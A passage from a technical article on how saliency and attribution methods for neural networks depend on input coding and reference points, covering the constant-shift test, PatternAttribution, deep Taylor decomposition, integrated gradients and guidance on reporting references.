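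Whether the pattern stays the same depends on how it is computed. The linear formula gives exactly the same pattern because it uses a covariance, which a constant shift doesn't change. For a dataset of the four black-and-white pictures, the pattern is (0.4, 0.2) before and after the shift, and the attribution is (0.8, 0.2). This attribution matches the squared-weight rule because the two pixels vary equally and independently in this dataset.

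The formula for neurons followed by a ReLU, whose numerator is E₊[xy] − E₊[x]E[y], has the same problem as in PatternNet. Re-estimating the numerator on data shifted by m adds the term m(E₊[y] − E[y]). The paper that introduced both methods uses the same numerator, and its definitions do not remove this term. Dividing by w times the numerator only rescales the pattern, so it cannot restore the pattern's direction.

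The term arises because the formula uses only one part of a covariance. The full covariance is a weighted average of this numerator and a matching one for the inputs with y at or below zero. A shift adds an error to each part, and the errors cancel in the average. In the two-pixel dataset, if we take y to be the sum before the ReLU, y is positive for half of the pictures. The average y is 1.5 for that half, −0.5 for the other half and 0.5 overall, so the errors are m and −m respectively. PatternAttribution uses only the positive half, so the error m remains.

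| How the pattern is obtained | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear formula, re-estimated on the shifted data | (0.8, 0.2) | (0.8, 0.2) |
| ReLU formula, Network 1's pattern reused | (0.73, 0.27) | (0.73, 0.27) |
| ReLU formula, re-estimated on the shifted data | (0.73, 0.27) | (0, 1) |
| ReLU formula with E₊[y] instead of E[y], re-estimated | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |

In the third row, the numerator changes from (1, 0.75) to (0, −0.25), and all the credit moves to the black pixel. This is as bad as the z-rule. The modified formula in the last row is invariant because it is a true covariance within the positive pictures. But the first pixel is white in both of those pictures, so its covariance is zero and it gets no credit.

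The claim that PatternAttribution is invariant "by construction" is therefore right for linear neurons, and for ReLU neurons if Network 2 reuses Network 1's patterns. The MNIST results suggest that Kindermans and colleagues did reuse them. Some pixels near the border are black in every MNIST image, so the ReLU formula gives them a pattern value of zero. After a shift of −1, these pixels would be −1 in every image, and re-estimating the patterns would give them a nonzero pattern value. Network 2's heatmap would then probably have shown scores in the empty border, but the published heatmaps looked identical.

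Reusing the patterns is reasonable, since the signal in the data has not changed. But the first-layer patterns then pass because the user carries them over, much as IG passes when the user moves the reference point. Someone who estimates the patterns from only Network 2 and the shifted dataset, using the ReLU formula, would get a different explanation from someone who started with Network 1. The upper-layer patterns don't have this problem, because the inputs to those layers are the same in both networks.

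### Does the theory justify any of these root points?

LRP's inventors chose its first rules by heuristics. DTD seemed to justify these rules with a Taylor expansion around a suitable root point, which would give a reason for preferring one rule to another. Sixt and Landgraf concluded that the root points do not, in general, meet the conditions of that expansion.

A ReLU network is linear within separate regions of its input space, and a first-order Taylor expansion is reliable only if the root point lies in the same region as the input. Sixt and Landgraf prove that applying the expansion layer by layer cannot enlarge the permitted region. They also computed root points for 1,000 random inputs to a three-layer network with ten inputs, ten neurons per layer, random weights and non-positive biases. For each of the four rules they tried, including the z-, z⁺- and squared-weight rules, some root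 points had a different gradient from the input and so lay in another region. Some even had the same network output as the input, so their difference from the input could not explain the output. This small, untrained network is enough to refute a general guarantee that root points stay in the input's region, but it doesn't show how often the problem occurs in trained networks. Sixt and Landgraf expect the problem to be worse in deeper networks, where the number of regions can grow exponentially.

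Zero is not a valid root point in general, even with negative biases. In the two-pixel example, Network 1 outputs 0 for the input (0, 0), but its neuron is off there and its gradient is zero, so an expansion around that point doesn't describe the active neuron. Network 2 outputs 2 for the same input, so (0, 0) is not a root of that network.

Their other results concern what happens if the root points do satisfy the conditions. Suppose first that each layer's root stays fixed when the input changes slightly. DTD then reduces to the gradient multiplied by the distance from the root point, plus the relevance of the root point itself:

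R(x) = R(x₀) + ∇f(x) ⊙ (x − x₀)

If the root x₀ is 0 and R(0) = 0, the rule is equivalent to gradient times input and fails the constant-shift test in the same way. If the root instead moves by m along with the data, the distance between the input and the root stays the same, and the method passes provided R(x₀) also stays the same.

If the roots may vary with the input, as they do in most of the rules above, the relevance formula also includes the rate at which the root changes with the input. DTD does not limit that rate. Sixt and Landgraf conclude that a suitable choice could justify any explanation, and they find no principled way to choose the roots. DTD therefore gives no basis for choosing between the z-rule and the bounded-pixel rule for pixels. The constant-shift test provides a reason from outside DTD to reject the z-rule, but it does not rule out the squared-weight rule, the bounded-pixel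 rule or PatternAttribution, which give different results even on two pixels.

Two papers from 2026 offer different theoretical foundations for propagation rules, but neither makes the rules invariant to an input shift. *Playing the Network Backward* represents propagation as a game between two players who move backwards through the network, and proves that the αβ-rules describe an equilibrium of this game. *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* derives the z⁺- and αβ-rules from an optimisation problem with a single solution. Of all the ways to pass relevance back that conserve it at every neuron, this solution stays closest to the proportions in which activation flowed forward. The game's payoffs in the first layer and the forward flow from the pixels both depend on each pixel multiplied by its weight. A shift changes these products, and therefore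 changes the equilibrium and the optimal solution. The solution is unique only for a given coding of the pixels, and the optimisation problem does not determine which coding to use.

Passing the constant-shift test also doesn't show that a rule works in the layers above the pixels, because the shift leaves those layers unchanged. Sixt and Landgraf trained a network to answer questions about pictures of simple objects, reached 93.47% accuracy, and computed 1,000 heatmaps with the z⁺-rule. Asking a different question changed the heatmap, but explaining a wrong answer instead of the right one left it visually the same. *When Explanations Lie* traces this to the upper layers. The z⁺-rule multiplies relevance by a matrix without negative entries at each layer, and the product of many such matrices approaches one that turns any starting relevance into the same pattern of scores. Of the modified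 propagation methods tested there, only DeepLIFT preserved the influence of the later layers. DTD with the z⁺-rule in the upper layers and correctly shifted bounds at the pixels would pass the constant-shift test perfectly but could still return nearly the same heatmap for every class.

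## Does failing the test make an explanation wrong?

A method that fails the constant-shift test gives two different attributions for the same picture and the same prediction. Kindermans and colleagues conclude that such a method is unreliable. In places they also write that it attributes incorrectly, which is a stronger claim and needs more support.

### The argument for input invariance

Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

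- The shift contributes nothing to the prediction.
- A reliable explanation does not depend on anything that contributes nothing to the prediction.
- So a method whose explanation changes with the shift is unreliable.

The shift contributes nothing only if one counts the bias correction as part of it. In the two-pixel example, Network 2 outputs 1 for the shifted picture but 4 for the unshifted one, so the shift does affect the score within Network 2, and the bias cancels that effect. Together, the two changes encode the same picture differently. The argument is therefore strongest as a claim that an explanation should not depend on how a developer happened to encode the data. Sundararajan and Najmi give much the same reason for affine scale invariance.

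Failing the test doesn't by itself make an explanation wrong. As Kindermans and colleagues point out, there are no correct scores to compare a heatmap with, so the only evidence of an error is the disagreement between the two heatmaps. At least one must be wrong if both are meant to measure the same thing, but the test doesn't show which. If they measure different things, both may be right.

### One picture, two questions

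Integrated gradients (IG) with a zero reference point gives (1, 0) in Network 1, where zero is black, and (0, −1) in Network 2, where zero is white. The first attribution explains why the picture scores 1 rather than 0, the score of an all-black picture. The second explains why it scores 1 rather than 2, the score of an all-white picture.

In both networks, painting the white pixel black lowers the score from 1 to 0, and painting the black pixel white raises it from 1 to 2. So neither attribution is wrong about either network.

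Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, make a general version of this objection. They argue that saliency methods disagree mainly because their reference points, which may be explicit or built into the formula, lead them to answer different questions. One of their examples is a network trained to predict

Y = X₁ + X₂ + X₃² + X₄ + noise

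where X₂ averages 2. For a case in which X₂ is exactly 2, a perfectly fitted model gives X₂ a score of 2 against a reference of zero and a score of 0 against the average. The feature looks important in one explanation and irrelevant in the other, though the model, the case and the method are the same. Sarpong and Commey similarly consider it usually ill-posed to ask which of two conflicting explanations is correct.

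Researchers sometimes deliberately change the question an explanation answers. *IG2* (2024) introduces a variant of IG that follows a different path and takes its reference points from other classes. The paper applies it to a text classifier that sorts questions by the kind of answer they call for. One sentence asks for the name of a revolt, and the classifier labels it as a question about an entity. Ordinary IG gives the most credit to "what" and "against", though neither word determines that class. With references from other classes, "what" gets much less credit, and the rest of the explanation depends on which class the reference comes from. For example, changing "revolt" would hardly turn the sentence into a request for a description, but removing "the name of" would bring it close to one.

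*Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (2025) applies the same idea to microscope slides of tissue. To explain why a classifier finds a tumour in a slide, the method samples its reference from slides without tumours. It doesn't use a zero vector because the classifier works on numerical summaries of image patches, where a vector of zeros may have an unintended meaning.

These contrasts are compatible with input invariance because references sampled from the data shift with the data. Input invariance allows any contrast, as long as changing how the input is encoded does not replace it with a different one.

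When a patterned shift changes the reference in this way, IG may answer a question that nobody would want to ask. For the checkered box, a zero reference in Network 2 corresponds to a black image with boxes darker than black in Network 1's coding. IG correctly divides the difference in output between the digit and this impossible image among the pixels. The attribution is therefore still correct, as the objection claims, but it doesn't help anyone understand the digit.

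### What the reader of a heatmap knows

The defence depends on a comparison that the heatmap does not show, so a reader of either map is likely to miss it and think the map describes the network alone.

Users often cannot put those words back. Sarpong and Commey note that many gradient implementations use a vector of zeros as the reference, and that users rarely see such choices. A user who accepts the default compares the picture with white without having decided to, because zero means white in a coding that someone else may have chosen. Kindermans and colleagues warn that people who do not understand what a reference point implies can easily misrepresent a model by accident. They add that their own discussion assumes known preprocessing and images that a person can inspect, assumptions that often do not hold for audio or text.

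This reply supports calling the methods unreliable, but not calling their explanations wrong. Two teams with the same photographs, equivalent networks and the same software could publish different heatmaps because they coded the images differently, and neither would have reason to suspect the cause. Stating the reference point removes the confusion if the report describes it as a picture, such as "a white image", because zero stands for a different picture in each coding.

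An explanation from a method that passes the test also needs to state its reference. Integrated gradients (IG) with a black reference passes under a uniform shift, but its scores still describe only how the input differs from black. Passing guarantees that the shift doesn't change this comparison, but it gives no reason to choose black over white as the reference.

### Local and global importance

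Srinivas and Fleuret object on different grounds, distinguishing between local and global importance. A feature has local importance if the output is sensitive to changes in it, and global importance if it makes a large numerical contribution to the output. In their view, Kindermans and colleagues fault global methods by a standard that resembles local importance. Critics who fault gradients for saturation, they say, judge a local method by global importance.

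Srinivas and Fleuret illustrate the gap with a function that equals x₁ + 3x₂ when both features are at most 1, and 3x₁ + x₂ when both are above 1. With a zero reference, IG gives (10, 6) at the input (4, 4) but (2.5, 3.5) at (1.5, 1.5). The gradient is (3, 1) at both points, so they find it counter-intuitive that x₂ gets the larger attribution at (1.5, 1.5). The result makes sense as an account of the change from zero, because two thirds of the line from (0, 0) to (1.5, 1.5) lies in the region where x₂ has the larger weight, compared with one quarter of the line to (4, 4).

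The distinction between global and local methods is useful, but it does not justify the failures in the constant-shift test, because integrated gradients (IG) is a global method and passes when its reference point moves with the data.

### Does the objection help gradient times input?

Gradient times input also compares the picture with zero, but the user cannot change this reference. To defend it in the same way as IG, one would have to show that it correctly answers the question that zero implies in each coding. In the two-pixel example it does so only in Network 2:

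| | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Picture that zero stands for | all black | all white |
| Score of the explained picture minus score of that picture | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 − 2 = −1 |
| Total from IG with a zero reference | 1 | −1 |
| Total from gradient times input | 2 | −1 |

Gradient times input takes the slope at the explained picture and assumes that it stays the same all the way to zero. This is true between the example picture and white, where the neuron is always on. On the way to black, the neuron switches off halfway, but the method still gives the white pixel a score of 2. Painting that pixel black lowers the output by only 1, so the score is wrong even for the change the method is meant to estimate.

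This error can grow as zero gets farther from the data. Suppose f(x) = x², for a feature with values around 0. At x = 1 and x = −1 the output is 1, and gradient times input gives 2 in both cases. If we add 10 to the feature and adjust the model to compensate, the outputs are still 1, but the scores become 2 × 11 = 22 and −2 × 9 = −18. The output at the new zero is 100, so IG with a zero reference gives 1 − 100 = −99 for both inputs. The shift has changed what IG compares the inputs with, but its scores are correct for that comparison, while gradient times input now gives opposite signs to two inputs with the same output.

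Simulations by Koenen and Wright suggest that this matters in trained networks. They generated data from 12 variables with known effects, prepared it in several ways, and measured how closely each variable's attributions correlated with its true effects across 1,000 test cases. Gradient times input did almost as well as IG and DeepLIFT for linear effects, but much worse for non-linear ones. When the preparation left the data uncentred, methods with a zero reference also got worse as the effects became more complex.

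Changing the question should not by itself cause such a decline. When the variables' effects simply add up, moving IG's reference point changes all of a variable's scores by the same amount, which doesn't affect a correlation. The decline therefore suggests that the scores are inaccurate. Koenen and Wright suspect that the linear approximation becomes less accurate when zero is no longer a neutral value for the data. For IG and DeepLIFT, they could correct the problem by using each variable's mean as the reference.

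A fixed zero also hides zero-valued pixels, like the black ball on a white background. *Input Bias in Rectified Gradients and Modified Saliency Maps* (2020) describes the same problem in Rectified Gradient, which also ends by multiplying the scores by the pixel values. In a synthetic example, this step erased a black box from the heatmap, and the box appeared when the researchers skipped it. In another case, scaling or normalising the pixels did not remove the bias.

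Zero is arguably the correct score for a black box when the comparison is with black, since the two don't differ. But a user who suspects that the network recognises the box needs a comparison with another shade, and the formula doesn't include one.

The construction of Network 2 lets a user choose the reference for gradient times input. To use a reference x₀, the user can subtract it from every image, correct the first-layer biases and apply gradient times input to the new network, which gives (x − x₀) ⊙ ∇f₁(x). The method still assumes a constant slope between the image and the reference.

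### When zero has a meaning

The objections to a zero reference are weaker when zero means that something is absent. Suppose a spam filter counts how often each word occurs in an email. A user may reasonably want words that do not appear to score zero. Gradient times input gives these words a score of zero. Plain gradients pass the constant-shift test, but they give an absent word a nonzero score whenever adding it would change the output.

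If a developer added 1 to every word count and adjusted the first layer to compensate, gradient times input would start giving credit to absent words. It would fail the test, but the sensible response would be to leave the counts as they were. For a method with a fixed reference, invariance to a shift is the wrong requirement when zero is already the baseline the user wants to compare against and nobody has a reason to move it. Invariance to a change of unit is still useful, and gradient times input has it.

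When the user can set the reference, both demands can be met. *Did the Model Understand the Question?* (2018) applies IG to systems that answer questions about images, tables and passages of text. Its reference is an empty question made of the system's padding vectors, with the image, table or passage unchanged, so the attribution explains the effect of the question's words. If someone shifted all the word vectors, the padding vector would shift too, and the reference would still be an empty question. A reference defined by what it represents keeps its meaning under a new coding, but one defined as a list of zeros may not.

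A physical zero is not always a useful reference point. Zero kelvin is the lowest possible temperature, not a convention, but a forecaster would almost certainly rather compare a day's temperature with a typical day's. If a model's output rises by 0.5 per kelvin, a temperature of 300 K gets a score of 150 when compared with absolute zero, but only 5 when compared with a typical day at 290 K.

One model can also have both inputs with a meaningful zero and inputs with an arbitrary one. Suppose that a linear model of house prices adds $20,000 per bathroom and $1,000 for each later year of construction. For a house with two bathrooms, built in 2000, gradient times input gives the bathrooms $40,000 and the year $2 million. Counting years from 1990, and adjusting the intercept to keep the predictions the same, reduces the year's score to $10,000 but doesn't change the bathrooms' score. The failure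 is therefore a reason to doubt the year's score but not the bathrooms' score.

The same issue arises with categories. If a dataset codes red as 0, green as 1 and blue as 2, zero is only a label for red, but gradient times input always scores red as irrelevant. With a separate yes-or-no column for each colour, zero means the colour is absent. Koenen and Wright found that zero-reference methods did worse with numbered categories than with separate columns.

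### What a pass leaves open

A method can pass the constant-shift test without using the network. For example, a method that gives every pixel a score of 1 returns the same map for Networks 1 and 2, whatever the shift. That map clearly doesn't explain the network's output, but an edge detector's map could be mistaken for an explanation. An edge detector responds to differences between neighbouring pixels, which a uniform shift leaves unchanged. On MNIST it would outline each digit in both codings, and it would fail only under a patterned shift, because the pattern's edges would also appear in the map.

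Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues showed in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) that some saliency maps look strikingly like the output of an edge detector. When the researchers replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, starting from the top layer, the maps from guided backpropagation hardly changed. Guided backpropagation passes the constant-shift test for every shift, but this stability is no evidence that it reflects what the network has learned.

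They also point out more broadly that every explanation method has invariances, meaning changes to the data or the model that leave its output the same. A user can reject a method if one of its invariances is incompatible with the task. For example, a map that stays the same when the learned weights are removed can't be used to debug a network. But someone comparing heatmaps from two laboratories that code pixels differently needs a map that doesn't change with the coding.

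How well plain gradients perform depends on the task. They pass the constant-shift test, but in Koenen and Wright's simulations they were poor at measuring how much each variable contributed to a particular prediction. In the regression example, they gave X₂ a score of about 1 whether its value was high or low. In another simulation, the task was to find the 10 of 20 variables that affected the outcome. For linear effects, gradients separated these from the rest almost perfectly, even when the network had little training data, while gradient times input generally did worse.

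## How should the reference point be chosen in practice?

To remedy the failures they found, Kindermans and colleagues suggest normalising the data before computing attributions. This makes the scores independent of a constant shift, but it also makes the average image the reference point, and someone still has to decide whether that is a useful comparison.

### Normalising the data

Subtracting each pixel's mean cancels any constant shift if the software recalculates the mean on the shifted data. Gradient times input and LRP then pass the test with their formulas unchanged.

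Dividing by each pixel's standard deviation also removes a change of unit. If x becomes cx + d with a positive c, the mean μ becomes cμ + d, the standard deviation σ becomes cσ, and

((cx + d) − (cμ + d)) / (cσ) = (x − μ) / σ

Pixels that never vary, such as those at the border of MNIST images, have a standard deviation of zero and need separate treatment. The kind of mean also matters, because subtracting one mean per colour channel, as is usual for photographs, removes a uniform shift but leaves a checkered box in the data.

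After normalisation, zero stands for the average image. In the dataset of four black-and-white pictures, that average is mid-grey, (½, ½). Gradient times input on the centred picture gives (½, −½) ⊙ (2, 1) = (1, −½), and the black pixel scores below zero because it is darker than average. If another team calculated the mean from a darker collection and got (0.1, 0.1), the same picture and prediction would receive (0.9, −0.1) ⊙ (2, 1) = (1.8, −0.1). Normalisation therefore stops the scores from depending on how the pixels are coded, but makes them depend on the pictures used to calculate the mean.

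The average may also be a state that never occurs. Higgs and colleagues give the example of the Lorenz-63 convection equations. In the original coordinates, zero is an unstable equilibrium that the system never visits, so attributions explain the departure from an impossible state. Normalising makes the mean state the reference point instead, but that may not be attainable either. They do see a benefit in giving little credit to variables close to their mean, because near-average conditions help little in predicting anything unusual.

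### What the common references cost

A reference with one fixed colour can hide features of that colour in the saliency map. *Input Bias in Rectified Gradients and Modified Saliency Maps* gives an example in which Rectified Gradient's map omitted a black box. The network had learned only to detect the box, which it did with 99.8% accuracy, so the map left out the only evidence for the prediction. On photographs of faces, the method's map for "eyeglasses" highlighted the area around a pair of dark sunglasses but not the sunglasses.

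Changing how pixels are encoded changes which colour the method overlooks. In a ResNet-50 whose inputs ran from −0.5 to 0.5, zero stood for middle grey, and the method suppressed the plumage of great grey owls. Leaving out the multiplication by the pixel values makes the owls and the sunglasses visible, but the scores then measure sensitivity and no longer divide the output among the pixels.

The problem also arises with data other than images. A blood sugar reading of zero would be fatal, but a saliency method that uses zero as its reference point would attribute none of a patient's high predicted risk to that reading.

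By 2020, researchers were comparing alternatives to a fixed-colour reference for IG on photographs. The maximum-distance reference never matches the pixel it replaces, but it is close to a negative of the photograph, so it can hardly represent missing information. A blurred copy removes detail but leaves smooth areas almost unchanged, so a clear sky or a plain wall gets little credit even if the network relies on it. A random image can match the photograph at some pixels by chance, which leaves speckles in the saliency map.

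Averaging over many references reduces these accidents. If the references are training images, each is also realistic. Averaging usually takes more computation than using a single fixed reference, because the average needs many samples to converge. It also combines several comparisons into one. In the two-pixel example, IG gives (1, 0) with a black reference and (0, −1) with a white one, and a reader cannot recover either attribution from their average, (½, −½).

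The 2020 comparison also tested the references by removing the highest-scoring pixels from 1,000 photographs and measuring how far the network's score fell. Training images and uniform noise did well as references. But when the test instead removed a region around the centre of each map's scores, all the references performed about equally, and only slightly better than random scores. Objects tend to be in the middle of a photograph, so the centre of even random scores was in roughly the right place. These tests give no firm reason to prefer one reference for every image.

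Even with a realistic reference, IG can still evaluate the model on unrealistic inputs. The images on a straight line between two photographs are blends of the two, like double exposures, and Higgs and colleagues warn that a line between two physical states may cross states without physical meaning.

### One climate prediction, four references

A reference point is easier to choose when the user has a specific question. *Carefully choose the baseline* (Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff, 2022) demonstrates this with a network that estimates global warming from a map of one year's temperatures.

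Their data came from 80 runs of a climate model covering 1850 to 2100, assuming continued emissions after 2014. Each run has its own natural fluctuations, such as El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific. Averaging the runs mostly cancels these fluctuations and leaves the forced signal, the part due to greenhouse gases, volcanoes and other outside influences. The network received a 10,512-pixel map of one year from a single run and had to predict that year's global temperature, averaged over all the runs. To do this well, it had to separate the forced signal from the fluctuations.

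The network had two small hidden layers, with eight and five neurons. Mamalakis and colleagues trained it on 70 runs and tested it on the other 10, where its average error was about 0.068 °C. They then used IG and Deep SHAP, a fast approximation to Shapley values, to explain its prediction of 15.4 °C for one map of the year 2022.

| Reference | Output for the reference | Difference to explain | Question | Where most of the credit fell |
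|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 °C everywhere | about 0 °C | +15.4 °C | Why is the planet not at freezing point? | 55°S to 55°N, parts of Antarctica |
| Average of 1850–1880 | 14.1 °C | +1.3 °C | What made 2022 warmer than the 19th century? | Himalayas, eastern Asia, the Americas, Southern Ocean, North Pacific |
| The year 2025 | 15.7 °C | −0.3 °C | What made 2022 cooler than 2025? | North Pacific, Southern Ocean |
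| Average of 2070–2100 | 18.0 °C | −2.6 °C | What made 2022 cooler than the end of the century? | Himalayas, eastern Asia, North America, Southern Ocean, North Pacific |

With the zero reference, the map mostly shows that the tropics and subtropics hold a lot of heat, which is true but not very informative about climate change. The Himalayas matter a great deal when the reference is the 19th century but hardly at all when it is zero, and the reverse is true of much of the deep tropics. A researcher who accepted the default of zero could easily have concluded that the network ignored the Himalayas.

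The other references also show what the network had learned to disregard. The 2025 map contained a strong El Niño-type pattern in the eastern tropical Pacific, but the attributions did not highlight it, which suggests that the network treats such patterns as natural fluctuation. The high latitudes warm strongly, yet they received little attribution in the comparisons with the 19th century and the end of the 21st. Mamalakis and colleagues suspect that temperatures there vary too much from year to year to indicate the forced signal reliably.

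The meaning of the zero reference also depends on the temperature scale. If the maps were in kelvin, a zero reference would mean absolute zero everywhere. The other three references are themselves temperature maps, so they would shift with the data.

IG and Deep SHAP gave almost identical maps whenever they used the same reference, so the reference mattered far more than the method here. This may not hold for larger networks, because Mamalakis and colleagues attribute the agreement to their simple network and nearly linear task. They also explained only one prediction.

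Higgs and colleagues suggest other references for weather forecasts, such as the normal conditions for that day of the year, a reference forecast, or another run from the same ensemble. Each corresponds to a comparison a forecaster might want to make.

### Looking for a neutral reference

Mamalakis and colleagues think that classification needs less variety in its references. The classes already provide the contrast, so one reference without information about any class should be enough. Sundararajan and colleagues similarly look for a reference whose score is near zero. Users can quickly check a proposed reference against either idea by running the network on it. But many different images can leave a network undecided, and they can produce different attributions.

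In *Guidelines for the Choice of the Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025) recommend that the reference for a two-class classifier lie on the decision boundary, where both classes have a probability of 0.5. It should also be within the range of the real data and as close as possible to the input. If the reference is farther away, the line to the input may cross the boundary several times, and IG then mixes gradients from different parts of the boundary.

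To find boundary points, Morasso and colleagues' algorithm starts from an example and checks which class the network predicts. It then moves the point towards a randomly chosen example of the other class, taking larger steps when the probability is farther from 0.5, and repeats until the probability is within a set tolerance of 0.5. The user runs this search many times and picks the result closest to the input. Morasso and colleagues prove that the step size is zero only on the boundary. This does not guarantee that the point reaches the boundary, because an optional setting also shrinks the steps with every iteration, and they could become negligible first.

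The tests used four synthetic datasets. Three had two or three features, and the fourth contained 2,500 simulated brain images in which 53 of 5,290 pixels carried information. On both two-feature datasets, the search found the same boundary as SplineCAM, an existing tool that computes it exactly. All the IG scores were positive with the recommended reference, but some were negative with references far from the input or outside the data.

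Positive scores are not evidence that the explanation is better, because the geometry produces them. The shortest line from the boundary to the input runs in the direction of the gradient at the boundary. For a linear score z with weights w, the distance from the reference is therefore a multiple of w, and IG gives

s = z · (w ⊙ w) / (w·w)

No entry can be negative. This is also the squared-weight rule from deep Taylor decomposition. For the two-pixel picture, the rule's root point is (0.6, −0.2), which breaks the requirement to stay within the data. Using the closest boundary point with allowed pixel values, (½, 0), changes the scores from (0.8, 0.2) to (1, 0). The requirements can conflict, and the result depends on which one is relaxed.

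Because the signs carry no information in this case, Morasso and colleagues recommend looking at the average gradient and the distance from the reference separately. A boundary reference suits a doctor who wants to know what tipped a scan into the diseased class, but finding how the scan differs from a typical healthy one requires a healthy reference.

### References inside the evaluation

Researchers often try to choose a reference point by measurement, but the usual metrics also require someone to choose what replaces a missing pixel. The deletion metric replaces pixels one after another, starting with those that a saliency method ranks highest, and adds up the network's scores along the way. A lower total is better because it means the score fell sooner. The insertion metric starts from an image made entirely of replacement values and restores the highest-ranked pixels first, so a higher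 total is better.

In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) compared more than 15 saliency methods on a ResNet-50, using over 2,000 ImageNet photographs. They varied only the replacement, which could be a single value, noise, a local average or a version of the image with some of its frequency content removed. The methods' ranking under the deletion metric changed substantially with the replacement. The ranking was similarly unstable on a vision transformer, a different kind of image network.

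A linear model explains why. Replacing pixel i with the value rᵢ lowers the score by

wᵢ(xᵢ − rᵢ)

and the deletion total is lowest when the pixels with the largest values of this expression go first. But the expression is also the IG attribution with r as its reference. The metric therefore favours whichever method compares the image with the metric's own replacement.

The linear score 2x₁ + x₂ − 1 is 1 for the picture (0.6, 0.8). Replacing the first pixel with black lowers the score to −0.2, while replacing the second lowers it only to 0.2, so the first pixel should be ranked higher. With mid-grey (0.5) replacements the scores are 0.8 and 0.7, so the order reverses. IG with a black reference gives (1.2, 0.8), which matches the ranking for black replacements, and IG with a mid-grey reference gives (0.2, 0.3), which matches the ranking for mid-grey replacements.

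Picard and colleagues prove that, for a linear model, gradient times input and IG with a zero reference are optimal when the metric replaces pixels with zero. They also state that plain gradients are optimal when the metric adds random noise between 0 and 1 to a pixel. They correctly show that only the weights matter here, but the ranking should be reversed. The noise raises each pixel by ½ on average, so disturbing the pixels with the largest positive weights first raises the score as fast as possible. This mistake does not affect their main point that the best ranking depends on the replacement.

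Insertion gave much more stable rankings than deletion, but this was because about 80% of its score came from images unlike anything in the training data. Insertion starts with an image full of replacement values, so methods score well mostly by quickly restoring something the network can recognise. Most of deletion's score came from images that were still fairly normal.

A good replacement should remove information without making the image abnormal. Picard and colleagues measured removal by how far the network's outputs fell, and abnormality by the distance in the network's internal features to the nearest training image. None of the usual replacements did well on both measures. The network even confidently classified images that consisted only of replacement values, so an image that looks empty to a person may not be neutral for the network.

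Filling the gap with realistic content does not solve the problem, because it can leave the evidence in the picture. If a network recognises huskies by the snow behind them, a generative model filling in a deleted patch of background will probably paint more snow. Picard and colleagues instead search for an image that makes all the activations in the network's second-to-last layer zero. This balanced the two aims better, but the search may not find the best image, and the image differs from one network to the next, so someone comparing two networks would be using two different references.

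### Networks that change the role of zero

Developers can also design the network so that a particular reference becomes natural. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, remove the bias from every layer. The output of a ReLU network then grows in proportion to the input, so the gradient is the same everywhere on the line from zero to x, apart from zero itself. Averaging it along that line changes nothing, so IG with a zero reference equals gradient times input:

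x ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∇f(αx) dα = x ⊙ ∇f(x)

One gradient calculation replaces the usual 20 to 300. This reduction matters most when developers use attributions during training, for instance to penalise a network for relying on the background. Hesse and colleagues cite earlier work in which using ordinary IG this way made training thirty times slower.

A network without biases cannot apply a threshold to the size of its input. Network 1 in the two-pixel example outputs 1 for (1, 0) and 0 for the half-bright picture (½, 0), but without biases it would have to output ½ for the second picture. Multiplying all the pixel values by the same positive number also cannot change which class has the highest score, and an input of zeros gives every class a score of zero. Hesse and colleagues call the loss of accuracy surprisingly minor. The explanation still depends on how the input is coded, however, because zero-valued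 pixels get no credit and compensating for a shift would require biases again.

B-cos networks deal with the dark pixels by feeding in each colour value v together with its complement, 1 − v. A pixel then has six numbers instead of three. Black is (0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1) and white is (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0), so no colour consists only of zeros. Each unit scales its weight vector to length 1, which gives ŵ, and computes

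(ŵ·x) · |cos(x, ŵ)|^(B−1)

where the cosine measures how closely the input and the weights point in the same direction. With B above 1, the unit responds strongly only when they align. Without biases, the whole network amounts to one set of weights for each input, and multiplying these weights by the input gives contributions that add up to the score.

The complement brings back a constant, because v and 1 − v always add up to 1. This makes the division of credit ambiguous, as a simple linear score on the two-pixel picture shows. Both rows below compute 2x₁ + x₂ − 1 without a bias:

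| Weights for x₁ and 1 − x₁ | Weights for x₂ and 1 − x₂ | Credit for the picture (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5, −0.5 | 0.5, −0.5 | (1.5, −0.5) |
| 1, −1 | 1, 0 | (1, 0) |

The black pixel can now receive credit, but the amount depends on the weights that training happened to produce. B-cos units push the weights to align with the input, which may favour some solutions over others. However, the user can no longer name a reference image.

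The complement also has to match the pixel coding. With pixels from −1 to 0, the correct pair is (v + 1, −v), which gives the network the same numbers as before and needs no compensation. If the software keeps using 1 − v, white becomes (0, 1), the pair that previously represented black. B-cos networks also require their own kind of unit, so a developer cannot use the method on an ordinary network as it stands and has to convert it or train a B-cos network.

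### What to report

Sarpong and Commey consider dependence on the reference a failure only if researchers leave the reference unstated or present the result as the only correct one. Their survey proposes a ten-item checklist for studies that use attributions. It covers the model and the output being explained, the features and any processing of the map, the reference, the meaning of an absent feature, the path, the axioms, the approximation, a randomisation check, measures of quality, and known failure modes.

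Such a report can be brief. One of their examples describes IG on a ResNet-50, explaining the score before the softmax, with a copy of the photograph blurred over 30 pixels as the reference and 200 steps along a straight line. For images, they advise against an all-zero reference in almost all cases and prefer a blurred or average image.

Under the item on references, a study can describe its reference as "zero", but that is not enough to reproduce a heatmap unless the study also gives the pixel coding and the normalisation. It also helps to report the network's output for the reference, as Mamalakis and colleagues do. If the output is 14.1 °C for the reference and 15.4 °C for the input, readers can tell that the map divides up 1.3 °C of warming. A study that reports a deletion or insertion score also needs to state the replacement value so that the score can be reproduced.

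Studies that compare several methods should use the same reference for all of them where the formulas allow it. Otherwise, as Mamalakis and colleagues warn, the methods can appear to disagree when they are being used to answer different questions.

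## Do explanations survive other changes that leave the prediction unchanged?

Kindermans and colleagues tested only the constant shift and called for work on other transformations. Researchers have since extended the idea to two kinds. Some transformations, such as giving a height in centimetres instead of metres, recode the input and need a matching change in the model. Others need no change in the model because its output does not depend on them. For example, a network that classifies molecules can be built to give the same answer however a chemist numbers the atoms.

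### Changing a feature's unit

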